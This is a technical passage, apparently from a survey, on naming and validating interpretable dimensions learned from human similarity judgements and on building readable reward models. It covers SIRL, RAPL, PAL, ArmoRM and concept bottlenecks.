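A name can fit the items with the highest loadings on a dimension but not the rest. Mahner and colleagues compared a VGG-16 dimension that seemed to represent animals with the matching dimension from human judgements. Animals had consistently high loadings on the human dimension, but some had very low loadings on the network's, which also had high loadings for natural objects, cages and mesh. A dimension that seemed to represent string also included things that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The same could happen with replies. If the 20 replies with the highest loadings all apologise for refusing a request, labellers may name the dimension "apologetic". But if the loadings track refusals, an apology for a late parcel would load near zero, and a blunt refusal would load highly.

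A name can also cover only one of two properties that occur together. Among the materials, the dimension "gemstone" tended to go with "round", and "hot" with "red". The model could separate these pairs because some materials have one property without the other. If every hot material in the photographs had been red, the model would have learned a single dimension for both, and labellers might have named only the colour. Likewise, if a reward model merged warmth and flattery into one dimension, labellers might call it "warm" and leave developers unaware of the flattery.

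Finally, labellers may name what they notice rather than what the annotators based their choices on. Suppose the replies that score highest on a dimension are all accurate and all use bullet points. Labellers can see bullet points at a glance, whereas checking the facts takes minutes, so they may write "bullet points" even if the annotators had grouped the replies by accuracy.

Measuring a dimension's influence on predictions doesn't show whether its name is right. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice probabilities changed. In the previous section's example with replies A, B and C, removing warmth would lower the probability that C is the odd one out from 0.82 to 0.19. The prediction therefore depends on that column of loadings, but the drop would be just as large if the column had the wrong name.

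### Does the dimension return from another random start?

SPoSE, VICE and SRF all start from random numbers, so training can produce different loadings each time. If a dimension appears in only one run, its name describes a chance result of that run.

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE 12 times to the same judgements and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, they could match 38.75 dimensions between two fits with a correlation of at least 0.8, which left about ten in each fit without a close match in the other.

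Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 can also differ in meaning. If one run has a dimension for pure warmth, and another has a dimension that blends warmth with three-quarters as much of some unrelated quality, the two correlate at 0.8. This matters when researchers copy names from one embedding to another. Mahner and colleagues gave each of their 68 human dimensions the label of its closest match in the earlier THINGS work.

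*VICE* compares the two methods over 20 random starts each. For every dimension, the researchers found the best match in each of the other 19 runs and counted the dimension as reproducible if the correlation was above 0.8.

| Items | VICE: share reproducible | SPoSE: share reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 1,854 objects | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| 36 foods | 87.4% | 62.9% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 76.8% | 71.6% |

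The difference for adjectives was not statistically significant. VICE's higher shares also come from shorter lists. For the 1,854 objects, about 38 of VICE's 44 dimensions (87%) reappeared, compared with about 42 of SPoSE's 52 (81%), so SPoSE found slightly more dimensions that reappeared but also more that didn't. A developer who wants to trust every name on the list would prefer VICE, but one who is worried about missing a quality might prefer SPoSE and delete the unstable dimensions afterwards.

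Picking the best match from many candidates makes some agreement likely by luck. To prevent this, the SRF researchers matched dimensions using half of the items and calculated the correlation on the other half. They ran SRF from 30 random starts, and its mean reliability was above 0.82 in every dataset. That figure includes the Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a correlation $r$ into

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

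A corrected value of 0.82 corresponds to an uncorrected correlation of 0.69. The correction estimates how reliable a test would be at twice its length. But a correlation over half of the items isn't systematically lower than one over all of them, so 0.69 is probably the fairer number to compare with the 0.8 threshold above. SRF also used the same number of dimensions in every run, whereas SPoSE and VICE estimated the number separately in each run.

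Dimensions for materials were more stable. Schmidt and colleagues fitted SPoSE 50 times, and 34 of their 36 dimensions had a reproducibility above 0.8. They then removed a random 18% of the materials, which eliminated about 45% of the judgements, and reproducibility fell by only 0.07 on average. The dimensions that varied most between random starts also changed most when materials were missing. Repeating the fit can therefore help find the dimensions most likely to depend on the choice of items, and it needs only computing time.

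A stable dimension can still be meaningless. In the earlier example of warm, detailed and funny replies, the unreadable loadings had the lowest penalty, so a fitting method that worked perfectly would return them every time. Simulations can help reveal this problem because researchers know the true dimensions. In the SRF simulations, recovery was accurate when each item had only a few properties and got worse as the dimensions overlapped more. Replies to a single prompt probably overlap a lot, since they share a topic and often a style.

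New judgements about different material are a harder test than new random numbers. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* derives 50 interpretable dimensions from 1.3 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,388 written nouns. The resulting similarities between objects correlated at 0.83 with those from the 49 photograph dimensions. This is encouraging for text, but the correlation compares only similarities, and different sets of dimensions can produce the same similarities.

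### Can the name predict loadings on new items?

In this test, labellers name a dimension after looking at some of the items. Other people, given only the name, then rate items that the labellers never saw. The researchers compare those ratings with the items' loadings on the dimension. A name that fits only the top items will fail, as long as the new items come from the whole range of loadings.

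The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues' list of properties. For each dimension, they fitted a combination of properties to the loadings of nine-tenths of 496 objects, then used it to predict the loadings of the rest. The median correlation between predicted and actual loadings was 0.58, so the properties accounted for about a third of the variation in a typical dimension.

That result could overstate how well a short name describes a dimension, because each prediction could draw on thousands of properties and a name has only a few words. It could also understate it. The list records whether an object has a property but not how much of it, while someone who hears "red" and looks at a photograph can judge how red the object is. People also often leave out properties that many objects share.

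The network's "animal" dimension shows why the new items matter. Mahner and colleagues used a generative model to create images with the highest possible loadings, and made heat maps of the parts of each image that raised a loading. Both the images and the heat maps fitted the labels that people had given. But these methods show only what makes a loading high, so they couldn't reveal that the name "animal" fails because some animals have low loadings.

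When the items are chatbot replies, the new ones should include replies to new prompts. A dimension named "cautious" might track caution in the medical answers the labellers saw but only length in answers about travel.

### Do separate ratings match the dimension?

A dimension should also help predict people's judgements in a different task. For the THINGS photographs, people rated individual objects on scales defined only by example images with high and low loadings. Riesenhuber explains that these ratings could predict how similar people would find pairs of the objects. People can therefore understand and use the dimensions. But the raters saw only examples, not names, so the result doesn't depend on whether the names are correct.

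SRF's developers applied it to 2.4 million word associations, in which people read a cue word and gave three words that came to mind. They then used the resulting loadings to predict a separate study's ratings of the same words. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.59 for how familiar a word is to 0.84 for how positive it is.

These predictions show that the loadings contain the right information, but not that the information lies in the named dimensions. The researchers used ridge regression, which gives each dimension a weight and penalises the sum of the squared weights. As with the reward head in the first section, rotating the loadings and the weights together changes no prediction. It doesn't change this penalty either, so a rotated embedding would get the same score even if its dimensions no longer matched their names.

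The same objection applies to some of SPoSE's results. Zheng and colleagues assigned 318 objects to 23 categories by finding each object's nearest neighbour in the embedding, and 84.6% of the assignments were correct. They also compared the loadings with ratings of how typical each object is of its category, such as a robin of birds, and found a median correlation of 0.55. Dense word vectors with 300 uninterpretable dimensions had the same accuracy on the categories and a correlation of 0.52 with typicality.

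A better test of a name looks at one dimension at a time and includes rival names. For example, if loadings on a dimension named "warm" have a correlation of 0.6 with people's ratings of warmth but 0.7 with length, the correlation with warmth is only weak support for the name.

### Does changing the property change the answer?

An experiment can separate properties that always occur together, which correlations can't do. Mahner and colleagues changed the colour, shape or background of images and calculated the new loadings. To get loadings for new images, they fitted a function that predicts each loading from the network's internal state. The function explained more than 75% of the variation in every dimension. The dimensions that seemed to represent the altered property mostly rose or fell as expected.

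That experiment measured the network's loadings, not people's choices. To test whether a dimension's name fits human judgements, researchers could edit one item and ask people the odd-one-out question again. For example, with replies A, B and C from the previous section, they could rewrite A so that its warmth falls from 2 to 0.5.

| Odd one out | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.42 |
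| B | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.33 |

If 40 people answer each version, the model predicts that about 33 will pick C before the edit and about 13 after it. If nearly everyone still picks C after the edit, warmth was not the reason people paired A with B, even if the labellers wrote that it was.

It is hard to change only one feature of a reply. A colder reply is often also shorter and less flattering, so a change in people's choices could have several causes. Researchers could write one version that removes the warmth but keeps the length, and another that shortens the reply but keeps the warmth. They should also include an edit that should make no difference, such as replacing a few words with synonyms, to measure how much choices vary anyway.

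### Automated labels and sparse autoencoders

Testing 49 names on 200 new replies each takes 9,800 ratings from a single rater, which makes automation attractive. A developer can give a language model replies with high, medium and zero loadings on a dimension and ask it to name the dimension. A second language model then receives only the name and some new replies, and predicts their loadings. The developer can score each name by the correlation between predicted and actual loadings, and reject the names that score badly.

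Besides using human labellers, Schmidt and colleagues used a language model to look for semantic features shared by the materials with high loadings on a dimension. The results closely matched the human labels for dimensions such as "mineral", but not for dimensions that depend purely on what an image looks like. The method relied on what is generally true of a material, which doesn't include how one photograph of it looks. The researchers also caution that a few words can't capture everything about a dimension, and that the most frequent labels are an imperfect summary, whether they come from people or a language model.

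Language models can read a chatbot's whole reply, so they avoid that limitation. But two language models may make the same mistake. If both confuse confidence with accuracy, one may name a confidence dimension "accurate", and the other may still predict its loadings well because it rates confidence too. People should therefore check at least some of the ratings, especially for dimensions with large weights in the reward.

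Sparse autoencoders need the same tests because their training also starts from random numbers. Two runs on the same data can produce different features, so a name for feature 4,012 in one run doesn't carry over to feature 4,012 in the next. None of the reproducibility figures above come from sparse autoencoders, which often have thousands of features rather than a few dozen.

That number also makes chance matches more common. If we compare a feature with 49 unrelated ones on 100 texts, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.2 by chance. With 30,000 unrelated features, it will be about 0.4. These figures assume that the features' values are normally distributed. Sparse features can have much higher correlations by chance, because two features that are active only on the same single text have a correlation of 1. Developers should therefore use one set of texts to match features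 between runs and another to measure the correlation, as SRF does with items. They should also use enough texts for each feature to be active many times.

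## From similarity judgements to a reward

Similarity judgements can give a reward model its dimensions, but they don't show whether people like warmth or want more detail. In the two-stage method, developers first learn an embedding from similarity judgements and freeze it. They then ask people which replies they prefer, and use their answers to fit a reward head that turns a reply's loadings into a score.

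### Fitting a reward head to fixed dimensions

Replies A, B and C from the odd-one-out example each have loadings for warmth, detail and brevity. Suppose people's preferences lead to weights of 0.2 for warmth, 1.0 for detail and −0.4 for brevity. Each dimension contributes its loading times its weight to the reply's reward.

| Reply | Warmth | Detail | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 × 1.0 = 0 | 1 × −0.4 = −0.4 | 0 |
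| B | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0 × −0.4 = 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2 | 1.8 |

These are the scores from the earlier Plackett–Luce example, so people choose C as the best of three with probability 0.65. C is also the most likely odd one out, with probability 0.82. But someone with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4 would score A and B at 1.6 and C at 0.2, so they could also pick C as the odd one out while liking it least.

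With the embedding frozen, the preference data only has to determine the 49 weights of a linear head, one for each dimension. But it can't do this unless the replies differ in the right ways. In all three replies above, the loadings for warmth and detail add up to 2. Weights of −0.8, 0 and −0.4 would therefore lower every score by 2 and predict exactly the same choices, although they would mean that people dislike warmth and don't care about detail. To rule out those weights, annotators have to compare replies that differ in warmth but not in detail, or the reverse. Developers can find such pairs by looking at the loadings before collecting preferences.

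The weights can be negative even though the loadings can't. A loading measures how much of a quality a reply has, so its minimum is zero. A weight measures how that quality affects people's liking for the reply, so it can be negative when people dislike the quality. If the weights also had to be non-negative, the reward head could at best give brevity a weight of zero, which would raise A's score to 0.4 and halve B's lead over A.

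Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, show how much that restriction can reduce accuracy. They simulated 60 users with different tastes, whose rewards all had to come from a few shared directions in a reward model's embedding. With one direction and no negative weights, an earlier method called LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing, because it couldn't represent one user liking what another disliked. Their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. LoRe did about as well once it had two directions, since the second could be the opposite of the first. Likewise, a developer who wants only non-negative weights could include separate dimensions for length and brevity, but people would then have a longer list to read.

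### SIRL: similarity questions about robot movements

Bobu and colleagues tested the two-stage method on robots. They separate the stages because a person's preferences change with the situation, while the features that matter stay the same. For example, a robot's owner may want it to keep a full mug of coffee away from a laptop, but may prefer that it keep a mug with only an espresso close to the laptop, so the rest of the table stays clear. Distance from the laptop matters in both cases, and only its weight in the reward changes.

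In their method, SIRL, a neural network turns each movement into six numbers, and the distance $d$ between two movements is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. If a person picks $p$ and $q$ as the most alike of three movements and leaves out $n$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(p,q) - d(p,n) + \alpha\big) + \max\big(0,\; d(q,p) - d(q,n) + \alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 1, $p$ and $q$ are 1 apart, and $n$ is 3 from $p$ but only 1.5 from $q$. The first term is zero because $n$ is already far enough from $p$. The second term is 0.5, so training pulls $q$ towards $p$ and pushes it away from $n$.

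This loss depends only on distances, which don't change when the embedding is rotated, so the embedding's six numbers have no individual meanings. The reward head is a network with two hidden layers, trained on pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. SIRL shows whether similarity questions help a robot learn preferences, but it doesn't produce a reward that people can read.

The researchers first used simulated people in two environments. One was a small grid with two obstacles and a laptop. The other was a robot arm at a table, where each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers. In both, four features determined the rewards, such as the arm's distance from the table and whether it held objects upright. The researchers compared SIRL with four other ways of obtaining an embedding:

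- an autoencoder, which learns to compress movements and reconstruct them without any human answers
- a network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people at once
- a network trained on the preferences of one person who cares equally about every feature
- an untrained network with random weights.

SIRL and the preference-trained networks were trained on equal numbers of answers, from 100 to 1,000. The researchers fitted rewards for 20 new sets of preferences on top of each embedding. With 1,000 answers, SIRL led to more accurate rewards than every alternative in both environments. With only 100, it did no better than the untrained network on the robot arm. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder didn't solve this, because it then only matched the autoencoder, which did poorly with the arm.

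The untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that only happened to correlate with the preferences in their training data. Splitting the answers among 50 people also left few for each person. These comparisons suited SIRL, however, because the simulated people judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined the rewards, whereas real people may notice other things.

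In the human study, ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the robot arm. Only two features mattered, the distances from the table and the laptop, and the researchers explained both beforehand. By their measure, the SIRL embedding was twice as predictive of these features as an untrained network. It also gave more accurate rewards ($p = 0.025$), even for a person whose similarity answers were left out of its training ($p = 0.043$). One person's similarity judgements can therefore help a robot learn another person's preferences.

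The gain was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants found that movements looked more or less alike depending on the camera angle. The study compared SIRL only with an untrained network, so it doesn't show that real people's similarity answers are more useful than the same number of preference answers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats similarity questions as a way to improve a representation rather than to learn a reward directly. For the first stage, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use a more direct question. They show people two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a named feature, such as its distance from the stove. People can answer that the scenes are equal, as they would if the stove were off in both. A network learns from these answers to adjust each feature to its context.

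In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. A study with 12 people found that they could teach the robot their own contextual preferences. The adjusted features lie between 0 and 1 and have names from the start, so a linear head on top of them would be easy to read. But someone has to list the features in advance, which isn't necessary with odd-one-out questions.

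### Learning what a robot should look at

Movements in SIRL consisted of positions and angles, but many robots have to learn from camera images, which contain far more irrelevant detail. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, learn an embedding of robot videos from three-way rankings by preference. They treat each ranking as the answer to an anchor question. The favourite video $i$ is the anchor, and the model assumes that the second choice $j$ is more like it than the last choice $k$ is:

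$$P(i \succ j \succ k) \approx \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

If the second choice is at a distance of 1 from the favourite and the last choice is at a distance of 3, the probability is 0.88.

The assumption can fail. A person might rank a very warm reply first, a detailed one second and a slightly warm one third, although the two warm replies are alike. Training on that ranking would move the very warm reply closer to the detailed one in the embedding. The embedding would then reflect this person's preferences as well as the replies' characteristics, so it would be less useful for someone with other tastes.

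A method called RAPL uses optimal transport to measure the distance between two videos. It matches the frames of one with the frames of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The same calculation provides the reward, which is higher when the robot's camera frames closely match those of a video that the person likes, so RAPL doesn't fit a reward head to preferences.

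In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings, robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, the success rate for RAPL was about 45%. When Tian and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward directly from the same 150 rankings, the robots succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Heat maps showed that this network focused on irrelevant parts of the image, whereas RAPL focused on the objects and the goal.

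RAPL had an advantage over direct prediction because it also used ten expert demonstrations, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Robots trained with five other image embeddings, which also used demonstrations and frame matching, struggled to get above about 10% too.

The embedding transferred to a different robot arm. Over the course of a video, the rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true one was 0.59 for the original arm and 0.47 for the new one, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for direct prediction. However, all of these experiments used a simulated person, who ranked the videos by their true reward without the inconsistency that real annotators show. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also uses preferences to align a robot's visual embedding with its user.

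### Preferences as distances from an ideal point

RAPL rewards a robot for coming close to an example that someone likes. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Coombs proposed, treats all preferences this way. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, describe a person's ideal point as the hypothetical item that the person would like best. It lies in the same space as the real items, and the person prefers whichever item is closer to it. If $u$ is the ideal point, and $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of replies A and B, a common version is

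$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(\lVert a-u\rVert^2 - \lVert b-u\rVert^2\big)$$

A preference between two replies then has the same form as an anchor question, with the person's ideal reply as the anchor.

Suppose someone's ideal reply has warmth 0.5, detail 1.5 and brevity 0. The squared distances are 5.5 for A, 2.0 for B and 0.75 for C, so this person ranks the replies C, B, A, the same order as under the linear reward head. Now add reply D, with detail 4 and no warmth or brevity. The linear head gives D a score of 4.0, more than twice C's. In the ideal-point model, D has a squared distance of 6.5 and comes last, because it has far more detail than this person wants.

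We can see where the two models differ by multiplying out the square:

$$-\lVert x-u\rVert^2 = 2\,u\cdot x \;-\; \lVert x\rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert u\rVert^2$$

The first term is a linear reward head whose weights are twice the ideal point. The second lowers the score of replies with large loadings, which is why a reply can have too much of a good quality. The third is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect any choice. The model can also represent dislike without negative numbers. This person's ideal brevity is 0, so any brevity lowers the score.

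The score is interpretable as long as its dimensions are. C differs from the ideal by 0.5 on each of the three dimensions, so each dimension adds 0.25 to C's squared distance, while most of D's squared distance comes from the detail dimension. But as with SIRL, fitting distances alone doesn't produce dimensions that people can name.

People may also mind a small error in accuracy more than a large gap in warmth. Researchers allow for this with a Mahalanobis distance, $(x-u)^{\top}M(x-u)$, in which the matrix $M$ sets how much each dimension counts and how dimensions combine. With $d$ dimensions, there are $d(d+1)/2$ numbers to learn for $M$ and $d$ more for the ideal point $u$, or 1,274 in total when $d=49$. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) points out that learning all of them from one person takes at least as many measurements as there are unknowns.

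If people perceive items in the same way and differ only in their ideals, a developer can pool their comparisons to learn a shared $M$. *One for All* (2022) proves that the number of comparisons needed from each person then grows in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$. In principle, the developer could estimate $M$ from similarity questions and use preference questions only to find each person's ideal. A full matrix mixes the dimensions, so the developer could restrict $M$ to one importance value per dimension to keep them readable.

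### PAL and personal ideal points

Even with a shared $M$, locating someone among 49 dimensions takes dozens of answers. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) reduces that number by describing each person as a mixture of a few typical users. If one typical user wants a warmth of 2 and nothing else, and another wants a detail of 2 and nothing else, then a mixture of 25% of the first and 75% of the second gives the ideal point in the example above. For each new person, the model only has to learn the proportions, which take a single number when there are two typical users.

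PAL learns from pairwise preferences and has two versions. In one, a person's ideal point is fixed and the model measures distances from it. In the other, the ideal point depends on the prompt and the model compares directions, so the same person can want warmth in a condolence message and brevity in a weather report. Both versions use a small network on top of an existing model's embedding, which doesn't have to be sparse or non-negative.

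PAL worked well when the researchers built the differences between users into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to images to create two groups with different tastes. PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike. But on real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, increasing the number of typical users in the model barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

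Chen and colleagues blame the way developers collect such data. Developers give annotators strict instructions about what to value, and some keep only annotators who agree with the researchers. In the training data of Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of preferences between images, users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged. Such data can't show whether PAL would capture real differences in taste.

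Because the proportions can't be negative and must add up to one, PAL can't represent a person whose ideal lies outside the range of the typical users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes this limit, and uses a dot product between features and personal weights instead of a distance. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) makes the same substitution in its implementation of PAL. With a dot product, each person again has a linear reward head, so the model can no longer represent an ideal amount of a quality unless one of the features does.

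*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also gives each person a weighted sum of shared reward functions, and reports that five answers from a new person are enough to beat a standard reward model. Eldagla and colleagues, however, found no reliable benefit from personal weights in either of two datasets that record who gave each answer, PRISM and Community Alignment. With five answers from each of 60 new people, personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. With more answers, they no longer lowered accuracy, but they didn't improve it either.

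The method can find personal tastes when these are strong. With an artificial preference planted in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embedding represents differently. One shared set of weights, fitted to all the answers in Community Alignment, did beat the original reward model by about 3 points. A developer might therefore start with shared weights and add personal ones only if they improve predictions on new answers.

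### When similar texts are not equally liked

Scoring replies by their distance from an ideal assumes that a person will like two nearby replies about equally. But a small change to a text can reverse its meaning. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) take a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and change "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A standard text embedding gives the original and the altered statement a similarity of 0.87, but gives the original and a statement that expresses the same opinion in other words only 0.82.

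They tested this with opinions from online deliberation, where people write statements and vote on or rate others. The 11 datasets cover 1,462 participants. Each test item contains a participant's own text and two other statements, one of which the participant rated higher. A model is correct if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text. This test applies the ideal-point model, with the participant's own text as the ideal point.

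The sentence-T5-XL embedding was correct 65.2% of the time, so closeness carries some information about preference. To find out whether this came from opinions or from wording, Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets. They had GPT-4o rewrite participants' statements, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in similar words. Sentence-T5-XL placed the matching opinion closer in only 48.3% of cases, slightly worse than guessing. Three other widely used embeddings did so in between 6.3% and 26.7% of cases.

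The researchers explain the failure by splitting an embedding into a part that represents opinions and a part that represents wording and style. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings, counts both parts equally. Suppose the right statement scores 0.10 higher on opinion and the wrong one scores 0.15 higher on wording. The wrong statement then wins by 0.05. If wording counted half as much, the right one would win by 0.025. The researchers prove that when wording tends to favour the wrong answer, as in the hard triplets, reducing its weight lowers the expected Bradley–Terry loss.

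They mainly address this by training the embedding on synthetic triplets of this kind, made from 2,000 political and social issues. They stop early because training for too long would teach the model to prefer different wording instead of ignoring it. Where votes on a topic are available, they keep the embedding fixed and learn a linear map from it to a 20-dimensional space in which distances predict the votes.

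| Method, using sentence-T5-XL | Participants' ratings and votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Embedding trained on synthetic triplets | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Linear map for each topic, with distances | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Linear map for each topic, with dot products | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The increase from 48.3% to 80.0% probably overstates the benefit of the synthetic training. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both the training and the test triplets, using the same instructions, and no participant voted on the test rewrites. The gain of 3.4 percentage points on participants' own ratings and votes is a better measure of the benefit. After the training, two of the other three embeddings scored well below 50% on the hard triplets.

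The linear map is stronger evidence, since it learned only from participants' responses and still did well on the hard triplets. It outperformed the synthetic training after about 50 labelled examples. Distances and dot products were equally accurate on participants' responses, but distances were better on the hard triplets. Blair and colleagues suggest that the extra term in the distance formula may capture a statement's quality, which dot products do not.

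These results don't rule out the two-stage method, because they concern text embeddings rather than human similarity judgements. A person comparing the statements above might well notice that one says "legal" and the other "illegal". The two-stage method can also work when similar replies differ in popularity, as long as every quality that affects preferences appears somewhere in the embedding, so that the reward head can give it enough weight. The original sentence-T5-XL embedding must have largely met that condition, because a linear map could recover people's opinions from it.

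The condition fails if annotators overlook a quality when they judge similarity but care about it when they choose a reply. In the Canberra example, replies B and C both have a long, friendly list, but C names the wrong capital. If annotators always grouped replies by layout, the embedding would have no dimension for accuracy, and no reward head could learn to score B higher for being correct.

Developers can look for such gaps by training a standard reward model on the same preferences. If that model predicts new choices much better than the reward head on the frozen embedding, the embedding is probably missing something. Developers could then collect more similarity judgements about replies like those in the pairs that only the standard model gets right.

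## Readable dimensions inside language-model reward models

Several research groups have built reward models with readable dimensions for the free text that chatbots write. These models learn mostly from pairs or ratings rather than three-option comparisons, but they show how readable dimensions work on text that nobody has judged.

The four main designs all turn a reply into a list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. They differ in where the numbers come from.

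### Directions from principal component analysis

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with the embedding $\varphi$ of an existing reward model. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtract the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen reply's embedding to get a difference $z$. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction $w_k$ serves as a reward head, and the total reward is

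$$r(x,y) = \sum_k c_k\, w_k^{\top}\varphi(x,y)$$

The researchers call this a Decomposed Reward Model. An embedding with 2,048 numbers has 2,048 such directions, and they use the first 100. They set the weights $c_k$ for a new user from a few labelled pairs, giving larger weights to the heads that predict those pairs better.

The directions describe how the paired replies differ, not which differences people like. Principal component analysis computes them from the average of $zz^{\top}$ over all pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged. People's choices could still affect the directions through the average of $z$, but the researchers assume that this average is zero.

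Luo and colleagues justify the method by approximating the Bradley–Terry loss and deriving an equation of the form $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$, $\lambda$ is a positive penalty and $c$ is a constant. Principal components satisfy equations of this kind. The researchers leave $c$ unspecified, but its value is $-1/4$, and no direction satisfies the equation when $c$ is negative. They describe the link to principal components as approximate, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

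One experiment used RPR, a dataset in which the better of two replies depends on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. With five labelled examples per criterion, the decomposed model for a small Gemma embedding was 90.0% accurate, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward head without those examples. But 100 random heads, weighted using the same number of examples, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many heads and a few relevant examples. With a larger Llama embedding, the best random heads accounted for only about a third of the gain.

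Luo and colleagues checked which head was most accurate for each criterion, but did not examine each head by hand to find out what it represents. In the Gemma model, one head was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity, and another was the best for humour and joint best for user-friendliness. These heads might represent broad qualities or blends of unrelated ones. The researchers also used the same pairs to pick the best of 100 heads and to report its accuracy. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would be right about 64% of the time. Chance can't explain the 96.4% for humour, but it could explain smaller differences.

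### Attributes with names from the start

ArmoRM, the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, has dimensions that are named before training. It learns from ratings of individual replies on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which the developers collected from eight datasets. A linear layer predicts each rating $r_k$ from the embedding of an existing reward model. A gating network then sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt, so safety can have a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a maths problem.

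Most of the attributes are strongly correlated with verbosity, so adding them up would favour long replies. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some of the predicted verbosity from each:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

The gating weights $g_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The developers choose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected attribute is uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI responses. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness 0.3, and their corrections are 0.4 and 0.2. Verbosity then has an overall weight of −(0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) = −0.34. The correction holds on average for UltraFeedback, so length could still influence scores on other kinds of text.

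The names of ArmoRM's attributes come from the rating datasets, but the model's predictions may not measure what those names describe. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, note that ArmoRM's developers did not evaluate the individual attributes. They also criticise the attributes for repeating definitions and for having unevenly distributed ratings. We can see that a reply scored highly for honesty, but not why, because the honesty score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers we can't interpret.

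Developers can also name dimensions without fixing a list in advance. In *From Weights to Words*, language models distil dimensions from people's reasons, each with a description of its low and high ends. A language model then compares replies on each dimension, and a separate Bradley–Terry model turns those comparisons into scores.

### Concept bottlenecks and the price of labels

A concept bottleneck makes a network predict a set of named concepts first and then base its answer only on those concepts. Laguna and colleagues apply this idea to rewards:

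$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

The ten concepts $c_k$ include helpfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt, but here they can be negative. The network learns from overall preferences and from comparisons of two replies on each concept, such as which is more honest. It also estimates how uncertain each concept score is.

Labelling ten concepts for every pair would be expensive, so the method chooses which labels to collect. The most successful rule estimates how much each label would teach the model. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model disagree about which reply is more honest, one giving reply A a 90% chance and the other 10%. Their average is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits. The label would settle much of their disagreement, and the difference, 0.53 bits, is how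 much it is expected to teach the model. If both versions gave 50%, the label would be expected to teach the model nothing, because either answer would fit both versions equally well.

GPT-4o labeled UltraFeedback, and the network used embeddings from Llama 2 7B, an older language model. Choosing which labels to collect by their expected information improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random. Choosing those with the most uncertain scores helped little, perhaps because some questions have no clear answer. Accuracy on overall preferences was similar for every selection method.

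However, the researchers calculated those overall preferences from GPT-4o's concept labels, so the experiments can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain what people prefer. Laguna and colleagues also don't compare their model with an opaque reward model on a benchmark.

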